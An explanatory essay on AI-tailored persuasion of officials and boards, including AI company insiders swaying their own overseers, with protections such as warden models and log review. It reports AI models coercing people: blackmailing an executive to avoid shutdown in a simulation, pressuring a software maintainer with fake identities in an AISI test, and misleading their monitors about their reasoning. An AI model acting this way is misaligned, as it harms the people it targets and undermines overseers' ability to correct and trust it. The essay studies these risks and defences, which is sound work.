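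The technology site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. An agent that profiles him in future could find those quotations in a copy of the article and treat them as his words. An AI-written news story about the director could mislead the adviser in the same way, so the adviser should check anything he quotes against the original speech or minutes.

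### Pressure from models in tests

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project and used fake identities to press one of them to accept malicious code. A maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations of the situation, the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

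In an older and better-known example from 2025, which was entirely simulated, Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other developers often did the same. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

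The threat was an attempt at coercion. The experiment measured how often models made it and did not test whether a real executive would have given in. The models it tested are out of date, and Anthropic has reported that its models released since late 2025 rarely or never make the threat in this test.

It is hard to know how far the newer results apply outside the test, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a simulation. A model may also mistake real people for simulated ones. In both the original AISI incident and the later simulations, Mythos 5 often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated.

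The adviser's folder could create a similar risk. If it includes evidence of the director's undisclosed consulting fee, an agent told to win her vote might, without the adviser's knowledge, threaten to report her. He can reduce this risk by leaving out anything he would not want an agent to use and by reading each message before it goes out.

### Impersonation of officials

A persuader can also impersonate someone the target trusts. In June 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. A State Department cable described voicemails to at least two of them and suggested that the impostor wanted information or access to their accounts. US officials said the attempts failed.

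In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin thought the questions were out of character for Kuleba and ended the call.

In early 2025, fraudsters in Italy imitated the voice of the defense minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked wealthy businesspeople for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred nearly €1 million, which the police later traced and froze.

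Moratti is the clearest example here of a prominent person who did what the persuader wanted. The fraudsters needed a voice he would believe, but they do not seem to have needed a detailed profile of him or an argument fitted to his views, since they told several people much the same story. This was a source effect that relied on trust in a minister who had no part in the call.

A cloned voice could let the adviser fake the one thing his letter lacks, a call from the fellow director she has known for twenty years. This would also be fraud, and easy to discover. Moratti's callers only had to fool him until the money left his account, while the adviser would have to fool the director for up to three weeks. She would probably mention the call the next time she spoke to her friend. Even if the fraud came to light only after the vote, it could give the merger's opponents grounds to challenge the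 result in court.

### Why a success might go unseen

These cases involve profiling, deception and pressure. None is a confirmed case of a tailored AI argument persuading an official or director. This is only weak evidence that such persuasion doesn't happen, because honest persuasion is much less likely to become public.

Something exposed each case. An employee leaked GoLaxy's documents. The agent that attacked Shambaugh published its work on a blog. During the AISI test, the model set off a security alert by sending data through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The people who heard from the false Rubio could check with the State Department. A persuasive, accurate letter to the director would set off no alarm and break no law, and if she found it helpful, she would have no reason to complain.

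Confirming such a case would also require showing that AI shaped the argument, that the director changed her mind, and that the argument was the reason. The adviser is unlikely to volunteer that AI was involved. The director may not want to admit that she changed her mind, and she might be wrong about why she did. She could talk with a model and then sincerely tell a reporter that she had read the debt schedule and made up her own mind, much as the data analysts rarely mentioned the AI agent whose arguments they repeated.

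The absence of confirmed cases rules out little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each successful attempt has a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. After 20 successes, there would still be an 82% chance that none had become public. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 300 successes, or about 30 if each had a 10% chance of becoming public. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence that AI is not regularly winning over officials by the thousand, but almost no evidence about whether it has worked a few dozen times.

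The lack of reported successes does not show that hidden ones exist, because there would also be none to report if tailored arguments had never changed an official's vote. Anyone who claims that AI has secretly won over officials needs evidence besides the fact that such successes would be hard to see.

Some AI-drafted lobbying has almost certainly succeeded, since lobbyists use language models to draft letters and briefings, and some of those documents must have reached officials who then agreed with them. But a lobbyist with the same facts might have persuaded the same official with a letter written without AI. No one has documented a vote that changed because a model found an argument that a person would have missed.

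The companies that run the models could provide better evidence. OpenAI learned about the large Chinese operation partly because a user asked ChatGPT for help with a status report on it. A company could search for requests to profile and persuade a named official, but it would have to read sensitive conversations, and it would have no record of a persuader who ran an open model on his own computers. Even with complete logs, investigators would know only what the persuader sent and would still have to work out why the official voted as she did.

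A lobbying firm could learn more by testing its own work. Before each important vote, it could list the undecided officials, record how it expected each to vote, and randomly choose which ones would receive arguments that a model had tailored to their records. The rest would receive its usual briefing. After a few hundred officials, the firm would know fairly well whether the model helped, but it would have little reason to tell its competitors or the officials.

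## Whether AI company insiders could sway their own overseers

The adviser to the hospital chain uses a model that anyone can buy, so the merger's opponents can use it too. The chief executive of an AI company may have a better one. Suppose the undecided director sits on that company's board instead, and the vote is on whether to release a new model that the safety staff want to hold back. The chief executive, who has worked with her for years, wants her to vote for release. He could get advice on how to persuade her from a model that nobody outside the company has used.

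No experiment has tested whether AI company insiders could use AI-tailored persuasion to sway their own overseers, and nobody has documented a case of them doing so. The evidence consists of arguments, scenarios and inferences from experiments on other people.

### The case about exclusive access

In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for worrying about exclusive access to the strongest AI. They argue that rival groups could keep each other in check if everyone had it, but they expect fewer companies, and fewer people within them, to have access.

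Rising training costs will leave fewer developers able to compete. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Within a company, many employees now use the strongest internal models because they need them for their research. If AI takes over that research, a few senior leaders could be the only people with access. They might also hide how capable their models are. When the study came out in April 2025, companies had no duty to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally.

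The study is about seizing a country with AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. The models of the time were far below that level. Winning one director's vote is a much smaller task, so it might take much less capable AI.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said AI companies would have exclusive access by default. But when the host asked whether a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access alone, he called it "a lot less clear". He thought the most obvious use would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems throughout the government and military.

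He also distinguished persuasion from strategic planning. He had been surprised by studies of AI persuasion, including one in which a model looked into the backgrounds of people on a Reddit debating forum before replying to them. He expected planning to improve later than coding or mathematics, because it is much harder to tell during training whether a political plan would have worked.

### Six premises about persuasion

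To show that insiders could use private models to sway their overseers, the argument needs six premises:

1. Insiders have stronger models than their overseers.
2. A stronger model is more persuasive.
3. Insiders know their overseers well.
4. Insiders have access to their overseers and have their trust.
5. A few votes decide the outcome.
6. The overseers lack equally good help.

Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their companies' public ones, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which could make the gap last much longer.

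The best objection comes from the same sources, which describe the unreleased models as difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests and say that some give their human monitors a false account of their reasoning. A chief executive who let such a model talk to the director could not be sure what it would tell her, and he might not even be sure of the advice it gave him. But he could have it draft a letter, then read every line himself before sending it.

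It is much less certain that a stronger model is more persuasive. The advances Mills describes are in reasoning about subjects such as mathematics, science and cybersecurity. In the British conversations, training a model with ten times as much computation added only about 1.6 points. In the later experiments, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at their speed and length. Public models already reply in under a second, so a private model cannot gain much by being faster.

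A small advantage could still matter in a close vote. Suppose the chief executive uses a private model trained with ten times as much computation as the public one the safety staff use. If both sides talk to the director and their effects simply add up, the chief executive ends up 1.6 points ahead. If the director's support starts at 47.5, with a standard deviation of 10, her chance of voting yes rises from 40% to 46%. With a hundred times as much computation, it would rise to 53%, but that gap is probably far too large for models released a few months apart. Both figures assume that she responds like a paid volunteer.

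The chief executive knows the director well from years of her emails, questions and votes, a richer record than the adviser's folder. But he knew her just as well before he had a model, and personal information added less than half a point in the British conversations. The only counterargument is that nobody has tested a record this detailed. He will know most regulators less well, mainly from hearings, letters and formal meetings.

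He also has access to the director and probably her trust. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not be more persuasive than a trusted colleague, but here the trusted colleague would be using the AI. The director knows he wants the release, so she can discount what he says. She may be less careful with the papers his staff prepare before each meeting, since a summary of safety tests does not look like an attempt to persuade her.

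On a small board, one member can decide the vote. Persuading one regulator may achieve less, because an agency's decision usually passes through its staff and lawyers and sometimes the courts. Other people can also reverse some board decisions, but not all. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies.

The claim that overseers lack equally good help is only partly true. A director can use public models, consult lawyers and talk to the safety staff. Finding the flaw in an argument may also take a less capable model than writing it did. But much of what she needs to check, such as test results and incident records, is inside the company, and the chief executive can influence what she sees.

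Three of these premises would apply to any company. The chief executive of a tractor company may also know the directors well, have their trust and need only one more vote. AI makes a difference only if stronger models are more persuasive and the overseers cannot match them. The evidence that stronger models are more persuasive is the weakest in the argument.

The chief executive might gain more by using the private model for ordinary work, such as finding a way to fix the problem that worries the safety staff. If the director then votes yes because the model is safer, she has made a good decision.

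There is a little evidence that AI companies are willing to use their tools for influence. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions one AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site focused on discrediting critics. But the site was aimed at the public, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would try to sway its own directors or a regulator.

### When the overseer's own adviser is a model

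An insider could try to influence what overseers' own AI assistants tell them, instead of sending the overseers messages. Many officials now use such assistants. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which draws on interviews with more than two dozen members of the US Congress and their staff, reports that they use chatbots to write speeches, sort mail from constituents and draft amendments. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions.

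The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff now use about half of them. The House and Senate also allow ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House allows Claude. In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including the words "Claude responded", into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill.

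House guidance forbids staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information or letting it finalize legislation. Most of the staff who spoke to the reporters did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished someone for breaking them. Some offices have stricter rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin, for example, does not let her staff use AI to produce final versions of speeches, and her office does unannounced checks.

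State legislators may rely on AI more heavily because they have less help. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) cites research that detected AI writing in as many as 15% of speeches in the British and Swedish parliaments. The politicians had not disclosed it to voters. But politicians can use AI to express opinions they already held, so their use of it isn't evidence that it influenced them.

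When an overseer receives a tailored message, she can consider the sender's interests. She has less reason to be on guard if insiders control her AI assistant, because it answers questions she chose to ask. The assistant can also change her view without making any argument, for example by leaving a worrying test result out of a summary.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. Congressional staff already encounter a mild version of this because Copilot will not write criticism of parties or politicians. That may be a sensible limit on an official tool, but it still affects what staff can produce with it.

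An assistant may also have a better profile of its user than an outsider could compile. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one Republican aide put years of his text messages into a personal Claude account so that it could build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. The messages presumably also contain a good deal about him, and an outside persuader would find them very hard to get. The Inquirer does not report any misuse of them.

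Perhaps the most important difference is that one model can advise many people at once. In the earlier example of three undecided directors, raising one director's chance of voting yes from 40% to 50% increased the merger's chance of passing from 35% to 40%. If all three used the same assistant and it raised each director's chance to 50%, the merger's chance of passing would rise to 50%, a gain about three times as large.

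Forethought describes a more extreme scenario in which most of a country's military officers come to rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. Plotters hack it and have it tell every officer at the same moment that a coup has broad support and is almost complete. Officers who might have resisted do nothing because each believes the others have accepted the coup.

An AI company that biased its assistant would be taking a large risk, because anyone can ask the assistant the same question many times and compare its answers with those of a competitor's model. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that a company that secretly trained a model to be loyal to it would have to worry that someone might discover this years later with a better test. The company's employees might also notice. Even an undetected attempt might achieve little. In the eight-week experiment, covert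 arguments in a chatbot barely changed opinions on a subject that seldom came up.

AI risk researchers disagree about how much a trusted AI adviser could mislead people without being caught. Some argue that it could be extremely persuasive without being unusually good at arguing, because it would earn trust by being right about hundreds of other things, and a false claim would then look just like the true ones.

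Suppose a director's AI assistant tells her that the company's head of safety tends to exaggerate. She reads the same claim in a consultant's report and two staff memos, but the people who wrote them used the same model. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the assistant gives her the weakest it can find. She has no reason to doubt this claim more than the assistant's other claims. If she checked everything, she would work more slowly than colleagues who trusted their assistants.

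A counterargument is that governments have long relied on human technical advisers who are often biased. They may exaggerate the threats in their own field or let their politics affect their advice. They have a fair amount of influence, and officials sometimes trust them too much, but they have not become extremely persuasive or destroyed any democracies. On this view, AI advisers become dangerous mainly when officials can no longer follow the issues and have to accept whatever the AI recommends, which is a problem of dependence more than persuasion.

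People who are more worried answer that a human adviser can influence only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. A single AI system could advise a large part of a government, filter what officials read and do much of that thinking for them. Competing models might expose its lies, but only if officials used several models and compared their answers.

The disagreement is partly about how capable the AI would be, since both sides expect trouble once officials can no longer judge the advice. In most of the uses that members of Congress and their staff describe, they still can. An aide who asks Claude for a list of local television stations, for example, can easily check the answer. Hulse has fewer people to check things for her. A director of an AI company could be in a worse position than either if she needs the company's own model to explain the technical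 risks of releasing its successor.

### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board is a real example of overseers reversing a decision about a chief executive. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. By the following Tuesday night, OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return with a largely new board.

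Pressure from staff and investors explains most of the reversal. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and the employees. Many employees also had money at stake in an upcoming share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could legally have refused, but they might have been left running a company with almost no staff.

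Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board under the agreement and were still defending the removal in 2024, so they had evidently given way without changing their minds. The pressure on them resembled coercion, although employees have every right to say they will quit.

Argument seems to have played a smaller role. A third director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, signed the employees' letter on the Monday and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He may really have changed his mind, but it is hard to say why. The company he had helped found was close to collapse, and Brockman's wife had reportedly pleaded with him in person. He could not reverse the decision alone, since the other three remaining directors could outvote him.

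Arguments may have had more effect on the employees. The board told them little about why it had removed Altman, so they heard much more from his supporters than from the board.

Altman could have gained far more from persuasion before the vote. The four directors who removed him were the smallest possible majority of a board of six, so he would have kept his job if he had persuaded any one of them on the Thursday. He did not try because he did not know the vote was coming. An AI system that detected a change in the directors' emails and warned him would have helped him more than one that wrote excellent arguments.

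There is no sign that anyone used AI to influence the directors. Although this is only one case, it suggests that a chief executive with the support of staff and investors has stronger tools than argument. A persuasive private model would be more useful to a chief executive who lacked that support, or in a vote that staff and investors never heard about, such as a board's approval of a safety report.

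### What might protect overseers

Telling people that AI wrote a message seems to do little to protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that previous research has not found that AI labels make messages less persuasive. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, advertisements matched to people's personality kept their advantage even when people were warned about them. A label does not help a reader decide which claims are false, but it could be useful to a board that wants to know how management produced a report.

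A warning about a specific conversation may work better. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people discuss four decisions with an AI: which candidate to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which fund to invest in and which strategy to present at a board meeting. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block or change what the first AI wrote.

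Without the warden, 65.4% of participants' decisions matched the option that the first AI was secretly promoting, compared with 30.4% with the warden. The reduction was 38 percentage points for the board strategy but only 19 points for the hiring decision, and the latter could be due to chance.

The warden also made people too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success at guiding them to the appropriate decision fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, for example, it too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

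The warden was a weaker model than the one it was watching, which is encouraging for overseers who have only public models, but the gap between a company's public and private models may be larger than the gap between those two. In most of the tasks, the hidden goal also led to a choice that was worse by the information participants had, so the warden had something definite to warn about. A vote on releasing a model may have no clearly worse option. A director should also get her warden from another company, because her chief executive could influence one made by their own company.

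Only indirect evidence supports the other main protections. One is to give overseers the same models that insiders have. Forethought recommends sharing general and strategic capabilities with the public or, where that would be dangerous, with many people inside the company, its auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. A director would need to be able to question the private model without the chief executive seeing her questions.

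Equal access would not help if the model favored the chief executive, so a director would do well to ask a competitor's model too, even a weaker one. Sharing models that companies cannot yet control is also risky. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but supervised access for a few directors would still be much less risky than releasing it to everyone.

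Independent staff could help the board find out what the company has left out, which a better model cannot do. An analyst who worked for the board could read the original test results and interview the safety team. The experiment with the legislative staffer offers weak evidence that officials listen more to someone with no stake in the result. But the analyst would need a salary and a job that the chief executive could not take away. If she relied on the company's own model to summarize the tests, the board would again depend on the company's account.

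The board could also ask the safety staff for an opposing brief, with the same page limit as the chief executive's. A limit should reduce any advantage he gets from AI, as limits on speed and message length did in the experiment with debaters. A one-page brief would also be short enough for someone to check every claim. Some risks take more than a page to explain, though, so both sides should be able to attach their data.

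Written records would let other people correct what the chief executive tells the director. Forethought also recommends that companies log how people use their internal models and review the logs for suspicious patterns. Someone who reads only one session may not be able to tell misuse from legal activities such as lobbying. One request from the chief executive for help with a letter to a director is little cause for worry, but if he asks thirty times about her fears, friendships and finances, someone should probably ask him to explain. Log review works only if he cannot turn off the logging and the reviewer does not report to him.

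Delaying a vote gives the director time to check claims and hear from the other side. It is less useful for letting the effect of a conversation fade, because that seems to take months and few boards can wait that long.

Delay can also help the chief executive. If OpenAI's directors had been required to give two weeks' notice before removing Altman, he could have rallied the staff and investors before the vote. A waiting period therefore makes more sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a model, than for decisions that restrain the chief executive.
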